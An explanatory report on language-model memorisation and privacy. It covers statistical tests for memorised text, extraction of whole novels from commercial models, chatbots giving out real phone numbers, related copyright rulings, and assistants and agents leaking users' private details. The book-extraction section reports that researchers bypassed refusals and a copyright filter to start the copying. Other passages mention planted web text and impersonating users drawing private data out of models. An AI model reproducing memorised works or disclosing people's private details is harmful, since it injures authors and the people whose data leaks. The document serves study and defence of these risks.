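Greedy decoding gives only a yes or a no, however, while most products draw tokens at random. Researchers therefore also calculate the probability that the model will write the exact ending. They do not need to sample any replies. They run the whole passage through the model once, read off the probability of each token that actually comes next, and multiply these probabilities. Luo and colleagues set out how to convert the result into a number of attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p<sub>z</sub>, the number n needed for a chance p of at least one success is

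$$n \geq \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

An ending with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of appearing.

Requiring an exact match also misses near-copies, such as a page of a novel with one comma missing. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give an example from *The Great Gatsby*. They prompted Llama 1 13B, an open model, with a passage from the book. The greedy ending differed slightly from the original, so it failed the standard test for an exact match, but the exact ending had a probability of 14.31%, or about one in seven. Including the greedy ending and one other close variant raised the probability of an exact or near-exact copy to at least 35.79%.

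Adding up the probabilities of every near-copy is impractical because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion versions of a 50-token ending differ from the original in at most two places. The researchers instead kept the 20 most likely partial endings at each step, then added the probabilities of those that finished within a few edits of the original. This total can be too low but never too high. The method takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples, whereas a reliable estimate from random draws can take 100,000. On Wikipedia text, counting near-copies raised the share of passages that OLMo 2 32B could reproduce from 1.42% to 2.57%.

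### Does reproducing a passage prove that the model memorised it?

A model can sometimes complete a passage even when no exact copy was in its training text. Liu and colleagues deleted every exact copy of the passages their models had completed, then trained new models from scratch on the remaining text. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages.

The researchers found a near-duplicate in the training text for every one of these passages that they looked up. They then applied a much stricter filter, removing any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target passage. The models still produced about 1% of the passages, mostly predictable sequences such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model had creatively reinvented a distinctive passage.

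They also showed that someone could exploit near-duplicates. They took texts too new to be in the models' original training data and created up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. In one experiment, they replaced every second token of a post about language models with a random one. After brief further training on the damaged versions, even a model with half a billion parameters reproduced the original post word for word. It could do this without ever processing an intact copy because different versions preserved different parts.

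Morris and colleagues raised a more serious doubt about whether extracting a passage from a model shows that the model memorised it. They removed duplicates from a collection of web text and trained models on samples of various sizes. Models trained on small samples could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. Models trained on large enough samples completed training passages no more often than passages they had not trained on. Morris and colleagues concluded that all the remaining successes came from general patterns rather than memory.

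Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, agree that reproducing a passage does not by itself show that a model memorised it. In a deliberately extreme example, they told a version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages word for word. By copying the prompt, it reproduced 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training text and 70.6% of 3,000 newer ones.

One published test counts a sentence as memorised if a prompt shorter than the sentence can make the model produce it. With a slightly loosened rule for success, Llama 2 13B met this test for both a famous line by the ice-hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

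Their solution is to compare each training passage with similar text that the model cannot have memorised. For Wikipedia, the test works as follows:

1. Choose 5,000 passages from OLMo 2's training text, taken from entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023.
2. Choose 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024, after the training data ended.
3. Give the model 50 tokens from each passage, and calculate the probability that it writes the actual ending.
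4. Decide how often the test may wrongly call an unseen passage memorised, for example 0.1% of the time.
5. Rank the control passages by probability and set the threshold accordingly. With 5,000 controls and a limit of 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-highest control.
6. Call a training passage memorised only if its probability is above the threshold, and otherwise draw no conclusion about it.

The fifth step works because an unseen passage chosen in the same way would be just one more control. Its probability would be equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in a combined ranking, so it would land in the top five about 0.1% of the time. In general, for a passage s and N controls, the test calculates

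$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls at least as probable as } s}{N+1}$$

and calls s memorised if the result is no higher than the chosen false-positive rate.

Cooper and colleagues ran the comparison with endings of 10 and 50 tokens. Under greedy decoding, the model either reproduces an ending or doesn't, so the false-positive rate is the share of controls it reproduces.

| OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia | 10-token endings | 50-token endings |
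|---|---|---|
| Training endings reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor for greedy decoding | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability threshold at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that threshold, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

Testing only training passages would suggest that the model had memorised 7.54% of the short endings. Nearly a quarter of those could be false positives, because the model also completes up to 1.84% of short endings in text it has not seen. The model reproduces far fewer 50-token endings, but these are much better evidence of memorisation. The control rate at that length comes from a single passage, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

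The thresholds differ because short endings are easy to predict. A 10-token ending must be almost certain before its probability stands out from the controls. For a 50-token ending, a probability of about nine in a million is enough, and more passages pass the test.

The results depend on how well the controls match the training text. If new Wikipedia entries are harder to predict than older ones for reasons other than memorisation, the threshold will be too low and the test will overestimate memorisation. Controls that quote older text make the threshold too high, so the test underestimates it. The researchers found 12 such passages among the 5,000 controls, and removing them raised the measured rate from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting.

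The same comparison gives a fairer test of the effect of model size, because larger models are also better at predicting text they have not memorised. With 50-token endings and a false-positive limit of 0.1%, the rates were 2.74%, 3.68% and 3.70% for the OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The test could not distinguish the two larger models at this strict setting. With a limit of 10%, the rates rose clearly with size, from 15.78% to 19.82% and 23.22%.

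Cooper and colleagues object that neither Liu's team nor Morris's removed near-duplicates from the text they treated as unseen. Liu's team would probably accept much of this, since they found the near-duplicates themselves. The two groups disagree mostly about when to say a model has trained on a passage.

The conflict with Morris and colleagues is harder to resolve, because they also compared training passages with unseen ones and found no difference. The results may differ because Morris and colleagues had removed repeated text beforehand, while Wikipedia articles circulate on the web in many copies. If so, their result applies to carefully deduplicated data, and the OLMo result to the data that developers commonly use.

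### When a memorised passage practically never appears

Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on four books from its training data. They paired each book with one that the same author published after the training data ended. For example, they paired Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* with his 2025 novel *The Secret of Secrets*. They then calculated how likely the model was to produce each 50-token passage when given the 50 tokens before it. To set the threshold, they removed quotations of older text from the newer book, took the probability of its most likely remaining passage, and rounded it up to the next power of ten.

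The thresholds ranged from 10<sup>−27</sup> to 10<sup>−21</sup>. Even numbers this small can be evidence of memorisation, because each is a product of 50 token probabilities. A stretch reaches 10<sup>−21</sup> if the model gives its tokens an average probability of about 38%, and no original stretch of Brown's newer novel exceeded that.

By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of Suzanne Collins's *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Only one stretch of text from Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct* passed, so the method does not find memorisation in every old book. The first two novels are popular, so the web may have contained many copies of them and quotations from them, although the researchers did not test this.

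Comparing against a single newer book is a looser test than comparing against 5,000 randomly chosen controls, and it gives no false-positive rate. But the results do not depend much on the threshold. When the researchers made the threshold 100,000 times higher, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still passed.

Few of these passages are likely to appear in a reply. A passage with a probability of 10<sup>−21</sup> would need about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. If users sent three billion prompts a day and every one contained exactly the right 50 tokens, that many attempts would take 2.7 billion years.

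Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage extractable only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and someone could obtain it within a realistic number of attempts, such as 100,000. Within that limit, a person who supplied the right prompts could expect to obtain 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7% with small differences. More than half of the book is thus memorised but cannot realistically be obtained by random sampling.

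This distinction also counters the argument that a model can produce any text by luck, like a monkey at a typewriter. A passage that appears within 100,000 attempts has a probability of at least about 3 in 100,000, which is more than 10<sup>16</sup> times the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code*, too large a gap for luck to explain.

Cooper and colleagues also extracted text without random sampling, using a search that keeps the 20 most likely partial endings at each step. It recovered 10.4% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, using about as much computation as 20 random samples per passage. That includes 1.8% of the book that random sampling would probably not have produced in 100,000 attempts. The search requires access to the model's probabilities, which an ordinary chatbot user does not have, and the prompts came from the book itself. A different prompt could also make a passage more or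 less likely, so the model may have stored a passage even if one prompt fails to produce it.

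## How much training text comes out of deployed products?

The tests on Llama and OLMo measured what a model has stored, under conditions unavailable to customers of commercial chatbots. Commercial products also use post-training and filters, so they may release much less text than their models have memorised.

### The first extractions

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) generated 600,000 pieces of text with GPT-2. They ranked these by several signs of memorisation, such as a much higher probability under GPT-2 than under a smaller model. They searched the web for 1,800 of the highest-ranked pieces, and OpenAI helped check the matches against the training data. They confirmed 604 as memorised, including news stories, software licences and error logs. Sixteen contained the contact details of private individuals.

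A third of the candidates were therefore copies, but that share doesn't measure how often GPT-2 copied, because the researchers had picked candidates that looked like copies. The 604 copies make up about one in a thousand of all 600,000 pieces. That figure is a minimum, because nobody checked the pieces that weren't picked.

In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT itself, including a word-for-word passage of just over 4,000 characters.

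### Whole books from commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract much longer texts. In August and September 2025 they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 through the interfaces that the companies sell to software developers. They could send prompts and adjust a few settings, but could not see any probabilities. They chose thirteen books, eleven of them under copyright in the United States. Most were books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised heavily, so the sample was biased towards successful extraction.

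The researchers gave a model the first words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. If the reply was close enough to the next few words of the original, they kept asking for more until the model refused, its output marked the end of the book, or they reached the request limit. They supplied no more of the book, so a model that strayed from the original had to continue from its own mistakes. This made the test harder than those on Llama and OLMo, which supplied 50 correct tokens before each new passage.

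Long copies are seldom perfect, so Ahmed and colleagues devised a score called near-verbatim recall. A program finds the runs of words that the model's text and the book share, in the same order. It joins neighbouring runs that are at most two words apart and discards any that are still shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and discards any shorter than 100. The score is

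$$\text{near-verbatim recall} = \frac{\text{matched words in the remaining runs}}{\text{words in the book}}$$

Suppose a model copies 60 words, changes one and copies another 50. The program joins the two runs and counts 110 words. If the second run had only 30 words, the total would be 90 and the program would count nothing. The program also doesn't count paraphrases or plot summaries, and it may miss copied passages that appear in the wrong order. The score is therefore more likely to understate copying than to exaggerate it. The 100-word minimum also makes a coincidental match very unlikely, which matters because the researchers could not inspect the companies' training data.

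The most striking results came from *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, a novel of about 80,000 words:

| Model | Safeguards bypassed to start the copying? | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost of the follow-up requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
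| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok began to recite the novel when simply asked to continue it. Gemini reproduced more than three-quarters of the book for less than the price of a paperback. In early runs, a Google safeguard against reciting copyrighted material cut off Gemini's replies, but the researchers found a way around it.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Claude then reproduced nearly the whole novel, and did the same with George Orwell's *1984* and two out-of-copyright books, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. Attempts that started from later chapters extracted other parts of the books, so the refusal does not show that the model had memorised only one chapter.

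Most of the experiments on copyrighted books yielded 10% or less of the book. With *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 produced its own version of the opening scenes, with the right characters and events, but scored zero because no matching passage was long enough to count. None of the models got past the first step with *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel by Courtney Milan. They also failed with the control, a novel published in July 2025, after their training data ended, as expected if the successes came from memorized text.

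A low percentage can still be a lot of text. Grok's score for *A Game of Thrones* was only 1.3%, but the book is so long that this came to about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1's score of 4% for *Harry Potter* came to about 3,200 words.

The researchers used different settings for each model, chose those that extracted the most text, and mainly reported the best single run, so the table does not rank the four models by how readily they leak. Gemini's score for *Harry Potter* varied considerably with the settings. The figures show how much a determined person could extract, and a different method might have extracted more.

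Newer models have since replaced all four. Ahmed and colleagues told the companies about their findings in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its own chat product, but in December the procedure still worked on some of the systems. The results cannot show how much text current models would release, but they do show that in 2025, products that anyone could pay to use still had entire novels in their weights, despite post-training and filters.

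### Copying in ordinary replies

Few customers would ask for the next part of a novel 480 times in a row, as the researchers did with Claude. Aerni, Rando and colleagues studied more typical requests in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024). They gave popular chatbots everyday tasks, such as writing a letter or a tutorial, without trying to obtain any particular text. They searched a large collection of web pages for every stretch of at least 50 characters in the replies.

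For some kinds of task, as much as 15% of the chatbots' text matched stretches of text on the web. Text that people wrote for the same tasks overlapped with the web far less.

Fifty characters is only about nine words, though. "Please do not hesitate to contact me if you have any questions" has 62 characters, so a letter that ended with it would count as partly copied. Five such sentences would make up 15% of a 2,000-character reply. An average of this kind therefore reflects stock phrases more than copying of anyone's work, and a match with a web page does not prove that the model memorised that page.

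The extreme cases are more worrying, because a low average rate of copying does little for an author whose page a chatbot has copied in full. Some replies consisted entirely of text that the researchers could find online, even though the prompts had not asked for existing text. Suitable instructions reduced copying on average, but Aerni and colleagues concluded that preventing the worst cases would take stronger defences. The study's percentages describe the products of 2024, which are now old.

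The method can also miss leaks of personal data. A phone number has about ten digits, far fewer than the 50 characters needed for a match, so a reply that revealed one could count as entirely original. Most evidence of such leaks comes from people who received calls as a result.

### Where did the phone number come from?

A chatbot can give out a private person's phone number because the model memorised it in training, copied it from a web page it found while answering, or made up a plausible number that happens to be real. The person who gets the calls cannot tell which of these happened, but the remedy depends on it. Taking down a web page stops later searches from finding the number there, but it doesn't remove the number from a model that has already memorised it, and there is no page to take down if the model invented the number.

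Eileen Guo reported on the problem in *MIT Technology Review* in May 2026. *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026) retells one case from her report, in which a software developer in Israel started getting customer-service calls after Gemini gave out his number. Novak says the general assumption is that chatbots are releasing personal details from their training data. The calls are consistent with that assumption, but he would also have received them if Gemini had found the number on a web page or made it up.

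Guo also covered research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva at the University of Washington. They are studying how people can use chatbots to find personal information about others, and the work was still going on in May, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026). This danger differs from the Israeli developer's case because the user is deliberately looking for a named person's details, while his callers wanted a business and reached him by mistake. The model need not have memorised a phone number, since a chatbot with web search can find it online.

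Matt Novak, a journalist at Gizmodo, asked five chatbots for his own phone number. ChatGPT gave an old address and a number he had used for many years before moving to Australia, adding that it could not verify whether the number was still active. Both appeared in a PDF of a records request he had sent to a US government agency in 2016, and he concluded that ChatGPT had probably taken them from there. When he asked for another number in California, ChatGPT gave him a different Matt Novak's number.

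Live search is the most likely explanation, because a specific document contains both details and Novak describes ChatGPT as searching. However, the document is a public PDF, so it could also have been in the training data. Repeating the question with web search turned off would be a better test.

Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini all refused to give Novak his number, Grok even after he said it was a matter of life and death. But when he gave them a number he shares freely and asked whose it was, only Gemini named him. One man's test cannot establish how often each product discloses a number, but it shows that products can treat the same request differently, and that a chatbot may identify a number's owner even if it refuses to give out that person's number.

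The cause is harder to identify in a case from Spain. *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes Fernando, a 39-year-old engineer who received, between August and October 2026, at least eight calls and messages meant for businesses. The first came from a woman who wanted a refund from an online pharmacy and sent him a screenshot of Google's Gemini Flash model giving his number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact. Other people wanted a used mountain bike, an order of mangoes or a car wash. Where Fernando could trace the source, it was nearly always Gemini Flash, but a Russian man looking for work as a cook had got the number from ChatGPT.

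Fernando's privacy suffered, and so did that of a woman who thought she was writing to a clinic. She sent him her name, her photograph and details of the gynaecological treatment she wanted.

Experts disagreed about the cause. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thought it plausible that the number appeared next to businesses on web pages (Elia, 2026, *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular*). Fernando, who has had the number since 2021, suspects that it used to belong to a company. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggested instead that the model might have generated the number without drawing on any business record. He pointed out that language models do not produce digits completely at random, so some combinations may come up repeatedly. Google also called the replies a possible hallucination, meaning false information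 that a model makes up (Radar Digital, 2026, *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number*).

An ordinary web search for Fernando's number found nothing. This makes live search a less likely cause but does not rule it out, because a chatbot may read pages that a search for the number alone does not bring up. The failed search is only weak evidence against memorisation, since a business directory that vanished years ago could still be in a model's training data.

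Most Spanish mobile numbers are a 6 followed by eight more digits. That allows 100 million combinations in a country of about 49 million people, so an invented number has a good chance of belonging to somebody. But if a model were equally likely to invent any of these numbers, a particular one would come up on average only once in 100 million inventions. Suppose, for illustration, that chatbots invented a million Spanish mobile numbers during those three months. Each number would then come up 0.01 times on average. For chatbots to invent Fernando's number eight times, it would have to be about 800 times as likely as the average number.

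Such a preference is quite possible, and the one phone owner out of millions who ends up in a newspaper is likely to be among the unluckiest. The ChatGPT incident is harder to explain as invention, because models from two companies would have to favour the same digits. An old web page in both companies' training data is a simpler explanation, but a single incident is weak evidence. Google and OpenAI could learn more by searching their training data for the number. The cause was still unknown when Elia wrote about the case in late November.

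Petrini, quoted in *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos* (Rueda, 2026), also said that Google's AI summaries had shown fake customer-service numbers that scammers had placed online. A model can repeat a false number from a web page it retrieves, even if it has not memorised or invented anything.

None of these cases gives a rate. Eight people contacted Fernando, but nobody has reported how many people asked a chatbot for a business's number and received the right one, or how many received his number and never used it.

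### Is a memorised text a copy?

Unlike phone numbers, books and song lyrics can be protected by copyright, which restricts copying. If a model's weights contain a copy of a memorised work, a company might infringe copyright merely by keeping the model, even if a filter blocks every reply that reproduces the work. Courts in Germany and England considered this question within a week of each other in November 2025.

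In the German case, GEMA, which manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics. According to the law firm CMS, GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorised protected lyrics and reproduced them in response to simple prompts. In the experiments on Claude and GPT-4.1, by contrast, the researchers first had to bypass the safeguards.

On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o "reproducibly contained" the lyrics, and that storing them this way was itself a reproduction under copyright law. It ruled that the replies repeating the lyrics also infringed copyright. German law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Herbert Smith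 Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that the court found this exception did not cover what OpenAI had done.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. It also ordered OpenAI to disclose information and left the amount of damages for later, according to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, a commentary that finds parts of the court's reasoning unconvincing. The court accepted that a company cannot easily remove training data from a finished model but still held the company responsible for preventing further infringement, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*.

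GEMA lost part of its case. The models had sometimes altered the lyrics, but the court decided that these errors did not seriously harm anyone's professional or public standing, according to the law firm MME (2026). The ruling covers only nine songs, as the European Audiovisual Observatory points out, so it does not establish that a model's weights contain all of its training data.

OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025. The appeal was still open on 31 July 2026, when the lower court ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, a company whose AI generates music. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that this ruling concerned six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", and was not final either.

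The OpenAI case could eventually reach the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose ruling would bind courts in every member country. An adviser to that court has suggested in a separate case that Google could be liable when Gemini's replies infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The court often follows such opinions but does not have to.

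In the English case, Getty Images, which owns a large collection of photographs, sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty dropped its claim about the training itself during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. One of its remaining claims was that the finished model was an "infringing copy", a term in British copyright law for an article whose making infringed copyright, or would have if it had been made in the UK.

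*High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025) explains that the High Court accepted on 4 November 2025 that such an article could be intangible. Software could therefore qualify in principle. But Getty lost this claim because the judge, Joanna Smith, held that a model which "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" is not an infringing copy (quoted in Engadget, *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*).

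The two rulings start from different facts, so they conflict less than they appear to. The Munich court found that the lyrics were in the model, while the English judge found that the model before her stored no works. Her reasoning may not protect a language model that can recite most of a novel. The courts also applied different laws to different kinds of model, so neither decision shows how the other court would have ruled on the same case.

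Getty argues on appeal that a model can be an infringing copy even if it doesn't contain a copy of the work. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal because reasonable lawyers might differ on the point and no court had considered it before. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, a company might be liable in the UK even if its model hasn't memorised any of the works it was trained on.

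In the United States, the evidence about outputs has been weaker. Ahmed and colleagues describe two cases in which judges found that training a language model could be fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Both judges noted that the authors who sued had not produced convincing evidence that the models could reproduce their books. The experiments on *Harry Potter* and *1984* provide that kind of evidence, but for different models. Ahmed and colleagues add that courts may also care how easily a model produces the text, including whether a simple request is enough or someone has to bypass safeguards first.

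## How can text given to a model during use reach the wrong person?

A model can disclose private information that was never in its training text but that people gave it during use. They type it into conversations, upload it in files, or let a chatbot save it as a memory, which is a note about the user that the software adds to later conversations. The risk grows when the model runs as an agent, which can operate programs such as email and calendars, because an agent can send private information to someone else before its user has read the message.

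### One text with no internal walls

Suppose Dana, an office worker, has told her AI assistant about her fertility treatment. She asks it to email her manager that she will be away on Thursday afternoon. Before the model runs, software assembles the context from the developer's instructions, the assistant's saved memories and Dana's request, in that order. One of the memories is "Dana has an appointment at the fertility clinic on Thursday at two". This method of adding memories as text before the conversation is popular, according to *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025). The model receives everything as a single sequence of tokens, and a label such as "private" only adds more tokens.

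A hospital's record system keeps a list of who may open each record and checks it before releasing anything, however the person words the request. Dana's assistant has no such list. The model calculates what is likely to follow "I will be away on Thursday afternoon for". The memory raises the probability of "a fertility appointment", while post-training raises that of vaguer phrases, such as "a medical appointment". If the first phrase still has a 2% probability, one draft in fifty will reveal Dana's treatment to her manager.

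A model can give private data to the wrong person even when its prompt says who may see it. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, gave open models a system prompt containing three invented people's records, as a hospital portal or tax office might. The prompt told the models to show a person's data only to that person or to a representative named in their record. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 8B gave the data to 96% of the genuine representatives, but also to 28% of users whom the record did not name. An ordinary permission check would have refused all of the unnamed users. Some other models were much better at detecting users who claimed to be someone else.

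Text planted in a document or web page can also make a model reveal data from elsewhere in its context, as *GapLeak* (2026) found with agents that browse websites.

### What counts as a leak

Dana would want her doctor to know about the treatment, so a list of secret facts could not determine what the assistant may write. Researchers mostly use Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity, which defines privacy as information flowing in the way its social setting allows. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists the five things that describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared, such as confidentiality. Changing only the recipient, from Dana's doctor to her manager, can turn a proper flow into a violation.

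ConfAIde, published in 2023, was an early test of language models based on this theory. Mireshghallah and colleagues report that GPT-4 inappropriately revealed private information 39% of the time. The test's scenes were simple, often with one secret to keep and one fact to pass on, whereas a chatbot with memory may hold a hundred facts about its user.

### Assistants with memories

*CIMemories* uses ten invented people, each with an average of 147 personal facts and about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or writing to a landlord. GPT-5 played people with three different attitudes to privacy and labelled every fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task. The researchers scored only the facts on which all three agreed. They gave the model under test all the facts about a person and had it write the message for each task five times.

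| Model | Private facts revealed at least once | Necessary facts shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

Some disclosures were glaring. A message to a company's benefits coordinator included the user's divorce case number, and one to a landlord mentioned that the user had lost a nursing licence.

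In the first column of figures, a fact counts as revealed if it appeared in even one message where it did not belong, out of as many as 200 or so. GPT-5's figures are therefore shares of facts, not of messages. The share was 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40, and 25.1% when the model wrote each message five times. Small chances add up here, as they do for rare failures. A fact with a 0.1% chance of wrongly appearing in each message has an 18% chance of appearing in at least one of 200 independent messages. People who use an assistant every day can expect more leaks than a test of single messages would suggest.

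When the researchers tried to protect privacy by telling GPT-5 to include only the bare minimum, it revealed fewer private facts but also left out more of the necessary ones. *CI-Work* (2026), a test of workplace agents, similarly found that agents that passed on more of what a task required also tended to leak more.

The judge in *CIMemories* counted a fact as revealed only if the message stated it in full. A draft that mentioned Dana's "next round of treatment" might tell her manager enough without naming the clinic. *InferPriv* (2026) found that readers could infer substantially more from assistants' replies than the replies disclosed directly. A privacy instruction reduced these leaks but did not eliminate them.

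### Agents that act for their users

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 246 tasks on working copies of a discussion forum, an online shop and a site for sharing computer code. Each task came with a chat, an email thread or notes that mixed useful information with private details. In one case, an agent asked to comment on a proposed code change also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence.

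Agents leaked private details in about 10% of tasks at best, when built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 46% at worst, when built on GPT-4o mini. Leaks were most common in long pieces of writing. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. Giving the agents a detailed privacy instruction with worked examples cut leaks to between 6% and 18% of tasks, though the agents then completed slightly fewer tasks. *PrivacyFlow* criticises the test for counting any use of the private details as a leak, regardless of who received them.

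A model may leak private details during a task even if it answers correctly when asked directly whether it can share them. GPT-4o mini answered such questions correctly 89% of the time but withheld private details in only 54% of tasks. Zharmagambetov and colleagues conclude that questioning models makes them look more careful than they are, but their own results don't show this for every model. Llama 3.3 70B withheld private details in 88% of tasks but answered correctly only 82% of the time.

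*FORGETMENOT* (2026) demonstrated the danger to people like Dana by having Gemini send emails for users whose personal details it remembered. Over the whole experiment, 71% of those details reached an outside recipient at least once, although the users had not mentioned them in the conversations that led to the emails. These details included a miscarriage, heavy drinking and a person's immigration status. By contrast, Gemini revealed only 10% of identifiers.

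### Do newer models leak less?

The best recent models seem to handle simple cases well. *AskWearables* (2026) tested assistants that use data from devices such as fitness trackers. In one task, much like Dana's, the assistant drafted a message to the user's manager. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon each leaked in at most one of 20 runs, even with all the raw data in their context. The open model gpt-oss-120b leaked in 37 of 40 runs. But even 20 runs without a leak show only, with 95% confidence, that the leak rate is below about 14%.

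Strong models still leak sensitive information in harder tasks. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks in programs such as Gmail, Slack and Google Docs. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asked for an update on job candidates to send to the engineering manager. An agent running GPT-6 Astra included a note that one candidate had disclosed a criminal record, which the manager had no right to see. Claude Opus 5 leaked least often, in 32.5% of tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash most often, in 94.4%. GPT-6 Astra leaked in 37% or 45% of tasks, depending on the software that ran it.

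These rates don't represent everyday use, because Guo and colleagues rewrote the instructions to get agents to share too much. For example, some instructions asked for a complete and self-contained briefing, but none asked for the private details themselves. The researchers then kept only the tasks in which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had leaked private details.

They also ran every task five times. If GPT-6 Astra had the same 45% chance of leaking in every task, about 95% of tasks would have produced at least one leak in five runs. Only 54% did, so some tasks must have leaked repeatedly while many others never did. Whether the model leaked therefore depended far more on the content of the task than on chance.

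The agents were most careful with information that looks sensitive. On average, they leaked 17% of the credit-card details and 29% of the US social security numbers that they should have withheld, but 85% of the personal preferences. Sharing some of those preferences may have been harmless. A person who checked a sample of the labels agreed with 94% of the items marked private, but thought it reasonable to tell hotel staff about some of a guest's preferences.

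Newer models are not always better at protecting privacy. In *MuPPET* (2026), a test of assistants in group conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked least, followed by the newer GPT-5.5, and every model leaked in a substantial fraction of conversations. Further training can also make a model worse at protecting privacy. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model trained further to be helpful may volunteer details of an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

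### Do reasoning traces reveal more than answers?

A reasoning model's trace, the steps it writes before its answer, often contains private data that the answer leaves out. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave open models an invented person's profile and asked about one item in it, such as the person's age, while the models were supposed to be booking a restaurant table. They told the models to write placeholders instead of real values in the trace. Most models used a placeholder less than 1% of the time, and between 19% and 78% of traces contained at least one real value.

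Green and colleagues examined 100 traces with leaks and attributed about three-quarters of the leaks to direct recall of a single item. For example, a model deciding whether to reveal the user's age would first write the age down.

Increasing the reasoning from 175 to 1,050 tokens raised the share of answers that protected private data by about 10 percentage points, but it also raised the share of reasoning traces that contained such data by about 12. Otroshi Shahreza found the same pattern in Qwen3 8B. With reasoning switched on, leaks in its answers fell from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies revealed a protected record in either the answer or the trace. Across the four families of reasoning models in that study, between 3% and 49% of replies leaked only in the trace. An instruction to keep personal data out of the reasoning made no significant difference.

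A leak in a reasoning trace matters only if someone can read the trace. Some products display traces, others store them in logs, and a model can also include reasoning in its answer by mistake. Green and colleagues found stray reasoning in about 5.5% of answers. They tested only open models, partly because many commercial products hide the raw trace, so their percentages may not apply to the leading chatbots.

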